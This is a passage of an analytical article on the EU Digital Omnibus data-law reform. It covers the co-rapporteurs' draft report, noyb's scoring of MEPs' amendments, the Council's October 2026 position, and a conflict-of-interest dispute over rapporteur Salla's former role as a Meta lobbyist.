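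Her co-rapporteur, Marina Kaljurand, is a former Estonian foreign minister from the Socialists and Democrats, the Parliament's main centre-left group. She objects to giving AI any special treatment. At a hearing in early 2026, Kaljurand criticised a plan to let AI systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. According to IAPP's *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*, she said the plan implied that AI needs fewer safeguards than other processing, and that it would end the GDPR's technological neutrality, the principle that the same rules apply whatever technology an organisation uses. The German technology site heise reported in *Digital "Omnibus": European Parliament brakes Commission plans for data and AI* that she also asked whether AI models are automatically safer than other applications.

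Nobody has shown that they are. The better defence of Article 9(2)(k) is that developers can't, in practice, find every sensitive sentence in billions of pages. But search engines have the same difficulty, so Kaljurand could fairly reply that any exception should cover everyone who faces it, whether or not they use AI.

Kaljurand also rejects the new definition of personal data. On 1 July she said that the omnibus shouldn't amend the existing one (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*).

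### The joint draft report

Salla and Kaljurand have to produce one text for their two committees. Kaljurand's committee, LIBE, produced a draft first. It would have strengthened protection against online tracking and deleted several of the Commission's proposals to ease GDPR compliance, according to *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* (Tar, 12 June 2026).

The two committees published their joint draft report on 25 June. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), it added rules on data intermediaries (services that connect data holders with those who want to use the data), more oversight under the Data Act, and cybersecurity measures. It also largely kept LIBE's safeguards on people's rights over their data and on automated decisions. The draft looks roughly divided by subject, with Kaljurand's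 committee shaping much of the GDPR part and most of the additions falling in Salla's field of industry and data markets.

People have the right to ask an organisation for a copy of their data. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse or charge for some of these requests, depending on why people make them. Turki (2026) reported in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights at work. Her article covers a study for the European Trade Union Institute, which concluded that the bill would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

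The joint draft leaves the Commission's definition of personal data, Article 88c and Article 9(2)(k) unchanged, so it makes no difference to the hospital's records or the start-up's forum posts. Barczentewicz explains that the draft contains what the two rapporteurs could agree on quickly, and that both have indicated they will seek changes on the issues it omits. The committees vote on amendments to the Commission's text, which stands wherever no amendment wins a majority, so if Kaljurand wants to keep the old definition of personal data, she needs a majority to remove the new one.

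Salla and Kaljurand presented the draft on 13 July, when lawmakers signalled that several parts of the Commission's proposal could still change, according to Tar (2026) in *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*. MEPs tabled more than 1,000 amendments by the 15 July deadline.

### Salla's own amendments

A rapporteur can also table amendments in her own name, and the ones Salla tabled lean more clearly in one direction than the joint draft does. On 12 October, noyb published grades for more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and ePrivacy parts of the bill. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, the website noyb built for the results, lists 43 of Salla's as lowering privacy and 8 as raising it. Her score, the number that raise privacy minus the number that lower it, is −35, the eighth lowest of any MEP. Another 43 of her amendments don't affect the score.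 Her EPP colleague Axel Voss has the lowest score, at −67.

Noyb openly opposes the bill. Its *Ranking*, the article that introduced the grades, said that lobby groups had "quickly taken over the process" and that the EPP was fighting hardest against users' rights. Its grading method also has problems. Every amendment counts the same, so an MEP who makes ten small changes to paperwork can score worse than one who severely weakens the definition of personal data in a single line. The site also counts reductions in "current or proposed protections", so an MEP who opposes the Commission's proposed browser setting for cookies would count as lowering privacy, although Europeans have no such setting now.

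Co-signed amendments also make the individual scores harder to interpret. Five members of the right-wing group Patriots for Europe each have 44 amendments lowering privacy and 24 raising it, while the whole group's totals are only 49 and 24. The site apparently counts a co-signed amendment once for every signatory but only once for the group. Colleagues may therefore have drafted some of the 43 amendments that Salla signed.

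Salla looks somewhat better on privacy in the same figures than in the ranking. The EPP has 248 amendments that lower privacy and 24 that raise it, a ratio of about ten to one. Salla's ratio is about five to one, the smallest among the eight lowest-scoring MEPs. If the group totals count each amendment once, her name is on a third of the EPP's amendments that raise privacy and about a sixth of those that lower it.

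Even so, noyb's bias can't easily explain a split of 43 to 8. A more sympathetic grader would have to reclassify 18 of the 43 as raising privacy to reverse the majority. It is fair to conclude that Salla wants a less protective GDPR than the one in the joint draft. The totals don't show how much less, because they count a change to a reporting deadline the same as a change to the definition of personal data.

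### The Council's position and the vote in Parliament

National governments took almost a year to agree. Cyprus, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2026, circulated a text in May that dropped the new definition and moved most of Article 88c into the bill's non-binding introduction. It also deleted the unconditional right to object, the other side of the bargain. Germany and Poland led a group of countries that blocked this text in June, according to EDRi. Ireland took over in July and reopened the negotiations.

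The Council agreed its position on 21 October. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that Germany had wanted an impact assessment first. The Council also rejected the browser setting for cookies, the only part of the Commission's bill that digital-rights groups had welcomed.

| Issue | Commission, November 2025 | Joint draft report, June 2026 | Council, October 2026 |
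|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Depends on whether the holder can identify the person | No change to the Commission's text | Keeps the current definition and adds rules on pseudonymisation |
| Legitimate interest for AI training | New Article 88c, with an unconditional right to object | No change to the Commission's text | Allowed under the existing Article 6, with a right to object |
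| Sensitive data left in training sets | New exception where removal is disproportionate | No change to the Commission's text | Allowed with new safeguards |

The Council's version would leave the hospital's AI firm with more doubt than the Commission's would. The firm would have to rely on court rulings and on the pseudonymisation guidance that the Council wants from the EDPB. The Finnish start-up would get most of what the Commission offered it. The Council also wants the Commission to report on whether the requirements are proportionate for small and medium-sized firms, which is close to Salla's complaint about digital rules.

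Salla has a better chance of winning on AI training than on the definition of personal data. The governments already accept that legitimate interest can cover training. To win on the definition, she would have to outvote her co-rapporteur's side in Parliament and then persuade the Council to reverse its position. White notes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states had opposed the new definition since February.

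As of mid-November 2026, the bill was still in committee and the rapporteurs were negotiating compromise amendments. Parliament has ordered its own impact assessment to make up for the missing one, though EDRi describes it as limited and not mainly about fundamental rights. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can the trilogues with the Council begin.

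## The dispute over a former Meta lobbyist writing digital law

In February 2026, seven watchdog groups asked Parliament to remove Salla from her post on the data omnibus, arguing that a former Meta lobbyist should not be in charge of revising the privacy rules that bind Meta. If she keeps the post, she will help lead the talks with the Council. Critics had objected to her career moves long before the omnibus, starting with her move from the Commission to Meta.

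### From official to lobbyist to lawmaker

When Salla left the Commission in 2020, she needed its authorisation to work for Facebook. She started within three months, while her request was still pending, and the approval came a month later, according to *The revolving door* (2022), by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German lobbying watchdog LobbyControl. The two groups called the Commission's judgement incomprehensible because Salla had worked on disinformation and election interference, subjects in which Facebook had a large stake. They also said the Commission approves more than 99 per cent of such requests. If that is right, the approval is weak evidence that there was no conflict. Their account also reflects badly on Salla, since she didn't wait for a permission she needed.

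Such moves were common. The groups found that 71 per cent of the Meta lobbyists who held or had held a Parliament pass had previously worked for an EU or national public body. Their count includes anyone who had spent two months at one, even as an intern, so it overstates how many brought real inside knowledge. Salla clearly brought such knowledge, because she had worked in a vice-president's cabinet.

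Her election in June 2024 raised the opposite worry, that she would bring Meta's interests into Parliament. Armangau and Vasques (2024) reported in *Private and public office* that Geese, who had negotiated the DSA while Salla was representing Facebook, wondered whether Salla would serve European citizens or her former employer. Salla replied that moving between the private and public sectors was "completely normal" and that public servants who know business make better laws. Adam Chalmers, who teaches politics at the University of Edinburgh, partly agreed, telling the same reporters that 90 per cent of such moves are "quite harmless and boring".

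Another newcomer from Meta was Dóra Dávid, a Hungarian lawyer who had worked for the company until shortly before the election. She also joined the EPP group and became a member of the internal market committee, where Salla was a substitute. Dávid said she had cut all financial ties with Meta, and her declaration of interests records that she sold her shares.

WIRED interviewed Salla later that year and also reported criticism from campaigners at LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, who said her positions were close to Meta's. She answered that she had held them before joining the company and that she owned no shares in it.

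An MEP without Meta shares gains nothing when the share price rises, but she may still feel loyal to former colleagues or hope to work in the industry again. Geese raised the possibility of a return to industry when she said that technology companies can offer far more than MEPs and civil servants earn. In 2024, though, Salla was not leading any digital bill.

### The claims in the open letter

Salla's appointment as ITRE's rapporteur became public on 11 February 2026. Two weeks later the seven groups, including Transparency International EU, Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl and SOMO, wrote to the committee's coordinators, the MEPs who share out reports among the political groups. Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026) published the full text in *Call to withdraw European Parliament’s Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*.

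The groups wrote that Salla had lobbied the EU "extensively" on privacy rules and had been responsible for Meta's whole lobbying team. They gave no example of what she had asked for, but the general claim is sound, since she ran the company's EU affairs during the dispute over data transfers. The GDPR was already in force when she joined Meta, so she had no part in the company's original lobbying over it.

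They added that regulators had issued Meta seven fines in five years for breaking the GDPR, totaling €2.6 billion. Nearly half of that must be the €1.2 billion fine of May 2023, which concerned data transfers made while Salla worked for the company. But a head of EU affairs doesn't usually decide where a company stores its data, so the fines are better evidence that Meta would gain from a weaker GDPR than that Salla did anything wrong.

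The groups were also concerned that many of Salla's former colleagues still lobby MEPs. They named nobody, but the claim is plausible because she had left Meta less than three years earlier. Meta has many other ways to reach lawmakers, and by the groups' account it spends more than €10 million a year on lobbying in Brussels. Even so, a lobbyist who used to work for the rapporteur can probably get a quick answer from her, or a hint about which compromise she would accept, more easily than a stranger from a small European company can.

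The claim about continued contacts is weaker. The letter mentions several meetings between Salla and Meta but dates only two, in September 2024 and January 2025. Both took place at least ten months before the Commission published the data omnibus and more than a year before Salla became rapporteur. They show that she stayed in touch with Meta as an MEP but not that the company lobbied her on this bill, and the groups did not say what the meetings were about.

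People who work on EU data law, including Meta's opponents, also meet the company routinely. The EDPS (2026) met Meta in April 2026 and noted that the company welcomed the Digital Omnibus and wanted more simplification of EU digital law. The EDPS responded by citing its earlier opinion criticising the bill.

MEPs have to publish their meetings with lobbyists, but those records are a poor guide to how much contact they have. Transparency International EU's *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in* found that members of Patriots for Europe, Parliament's third-largest group, accounted for only 4 per cent of all published meetings. Many MEPs also entered organisations under names that did not match the EU's lobby register, which makes those organisations hard to trace. Even complete records of formal meetings would not include informal contact, such as a conversation between former colleagues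 at a reception.

The most serious allegation in the letter concerns shares in a defence company, not Meta. The groups wrote that Salla had owned the shares without listing them in her declaration of private interests, and that she sold them in April 2025 after the investigative news site Follow the Money reported on them. They pointed out that Parliament was discussing a large increase in defence industry subsidies at the time, and said they knew of no official investigation. They did not name the company or give the size of the holding, so it is hard to judge how much she stood to gain. But someone who owns shares in an industry while deciding on its subsidies has a direct financial interest, much more direct than that of a former employee.

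### What the rules require

Article 3 of Parliament's code of conduct says that an MEP has a conflict of interest if a private interest could improperly influence how she does her job. The interest can be direct or indirect, and may involve money, family, emotional ties or something else. A salary that ended in April 2023 isn't an obvious example, but close ties with people who now lobby on the bill might be, because the definition is broad and covers potential as well as actual influence.

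Rapporteurs must declare whether they are aware of such a conflict by ticking one of two boxes on a form. Salla filed her declaration on 12 February 2026, the day after news of the appointment, and did not mention Meta in it. The seven groups said that she should have indicated her work there as a potential conflict, but the form refers to "having" a conflict and has no box for a potential one. An MEP who believes that her old job doesn't influence her can truthfully declare that she is not aware of a conflict.

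The form is a weak safeguard because it records the MEP's own opinion on a question that other people should answer. Committees are supposed to examine the declarations of would-be rapporteurs, according to Armangau and Vasques, but the committee that examines the form also wants to make the appointment.

Salla's time at Meta was well known among people in Brussels who follow digital policy, and MEPs list their jobs from the three years before they took office in a declaration of private interests. It would therefore be unfair to accuse her of hiding it.

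The EU's waiting periods don't help her critics either, because they apply to people leaving public office:

| Person | Wait before lobbying or similar work |
|---|---|
| Former Commission president | 3 years |
| Former commissioner | 2 years |
| Former president of the European Council | 18 months |
| Former MEP | 6 months |
| Person entering Parliament from a company | None |

Parliament introduced the six-month wait for its former members after Qatargate, a scandal over alleged payments from Qatar to MEPs. Geese wants a serious waiting period for jobs with a high risk of conflict of interest. For people entering Parliament, a waiting period would have to apply to particular bills, since barring an elected member from her seat would override the voters. Salla became rapporteur for the data omnibus two years and ten months after leaving Meta. A two-year ban on handling bills that affect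 a former employer would have expired in April 2025. A three-year ban would have blocked her appointment, but with only two months left to run.

A case from two months earlier suggests that the watchdogs distinguished a past job from a present interest. In December 2025, Transparency International EU and nine other organisations filed a complaint about the outside interests of Jörgen Warborn, rapporteur for an earlier omnibus bill, with Parliament's Advisory Committee, which deals with breaches of the code (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2025, *Ten civil society organisations submit conflict-of-interest complaint on leading Omnibus MEP*). In Salla's case, they instead asked the coordinators for a political decision.

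On the public evidence, Salla did not break a rule by taking the job. Not declaring her shares would have broken one if the groups' account is right and the code required her to list them. Even if the rules allowed the appointment, choosing someone whose former team lobbies on EU digital law gave the public good reason to doubt the result. The EPP could easily have avoided this by choosing another of its members on ITRE.

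### How Parliament responded

Two Belgian members of ITRE gave The Brussels Times different views of the appointment. Sara Matthieu of the Greens called it "unacceptable", because Meta had spent years fighting the rules that Salla would now negotiate, and joined the call to replace her. Yvan Verougstraete, a centrist and one of the committee's vice-chairs, said the appointment raised legitimate questions but Salla's experience could be "an asset", because someone who knows the platforms' strategies from the inside can anticipate them. He also asked for "extra vigilance" and said it was up to Salla to show that she was acting in the general European interest.

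Verougstraete's comparison would better suit an enforcement job, because a gamekeeper applies rules that someone else has written, whereas the rapporteurs on the data omnibus help decide how far to relax the rules. Salla's inside knowledge might help her close loopholes that Meta would exploit, but only if she wants to, and by noyb's count most of the amendments she has signed reduce privacy protection. Verougstraete's point that no single MEP controls the text is stronger, since Kaljurand leads the work equally with Salla and opposes some of the bill's main changes.

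Salla told the newspaper that she wanted clear, workable digital rules that supported competitiveness "while continuing to protect European people's rights". Table.Media's *Digital omnibus* (2026) reports that, in an interview at the time of the letter, she denied any bias and pointed to her transparency declarations, which she said she had filed correctly. That answer is reasonable on Meta, but it makes the allegation about the defence shares more damaging, because an MEP who relies on her declarations needs a record of filing them completely.

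The EPP did not answer The Brussels Times, and Wouter Beke, a Belgian member of the group who also sits on ITRE, declined to comment. But the group's later actions suggest that it stood by Salla. On 1 July 2026 it held a hearing on the omnibus on behalf of Salla and her colleague Oliver Schenk. Its invitation, *Digital Omnibus*, presented the bill as a way to ease compliance and foster AI. Salla was still ITRE's co-rapporteur when she and Kaljurand presented their joint draft on 13 July.

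### What agreement with Meta can show

Meta and Salla both want looser data rules. Many others want the same changes, though Salla's critics treat her agreement with Meta as a sign of the company's influence. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), by the watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares the Commission's proposals with what lobbyists had asked for. DigitalEurope, an association whose members include all the largest American technology companies, and Microsoft's German branch asked for much the same change to the definition of personal data. Almost every trade association and company lobbied for legitimate interest to cover AI training.

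Some of the pressure came from outside the technology industry. The German government, like Google, pushed for limits on people's requests for copies of their data. The watchdogs concluded that insurers had mainly driven the proposal to make it easier for companies to automate important decisions about people, such as whether to offer them credit.

The comparison supports the view that the bill suits large technology companies, but it is not evidence that Salla shaped the bill for Meta, because the Commission published all these proposals before she became rapporteur.

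Salla's positions are also normal for her party. Axel Voss, an EPP colleague who never worked for Meta, has a much lower score than hers in noyb's ranking of amendments. GDPR-OMNIBUS gives the Greens a score of +17 and the Socialists and Democrats +12, so an MEP's group is a good indication of how noyb will grade her. Salla might well have signed similar amendments if she had never worked for Meta.

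The comparison with her party has a flaw, though. Meta's lobbyists, whom Salla once led, were trying to persuade MEPs, including members of the EPP. If they succeeded, some of her colleagues' views may also reflect Meta's influence.

Her claim that she held her views before joining Meta is plausible, since she had already worked for a commissioner responsible for growth and competitiveness. But the job could still have influenced her views. Companies tend to hire lobbyists who already agree with them, and three years of arguing for a company's positions can turn a mild preference into a firm one.

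The best evidence that Meta doesn't dictate Salla's views is that she has called for measures that would hurt it, such as higher taxes on foreign digital companies and pushing Meta out of the European market. But her power is mainly over the GDPR, where her position is much closer to the company's.

A stronger sign of favouritism would be an amendment that helped Meta far more than its European rivals, such as one that made it easier to combine data from several very large services. Noyb's scores measure only whether an amendment strengthens or weakens privacy, not which companies would benefit.
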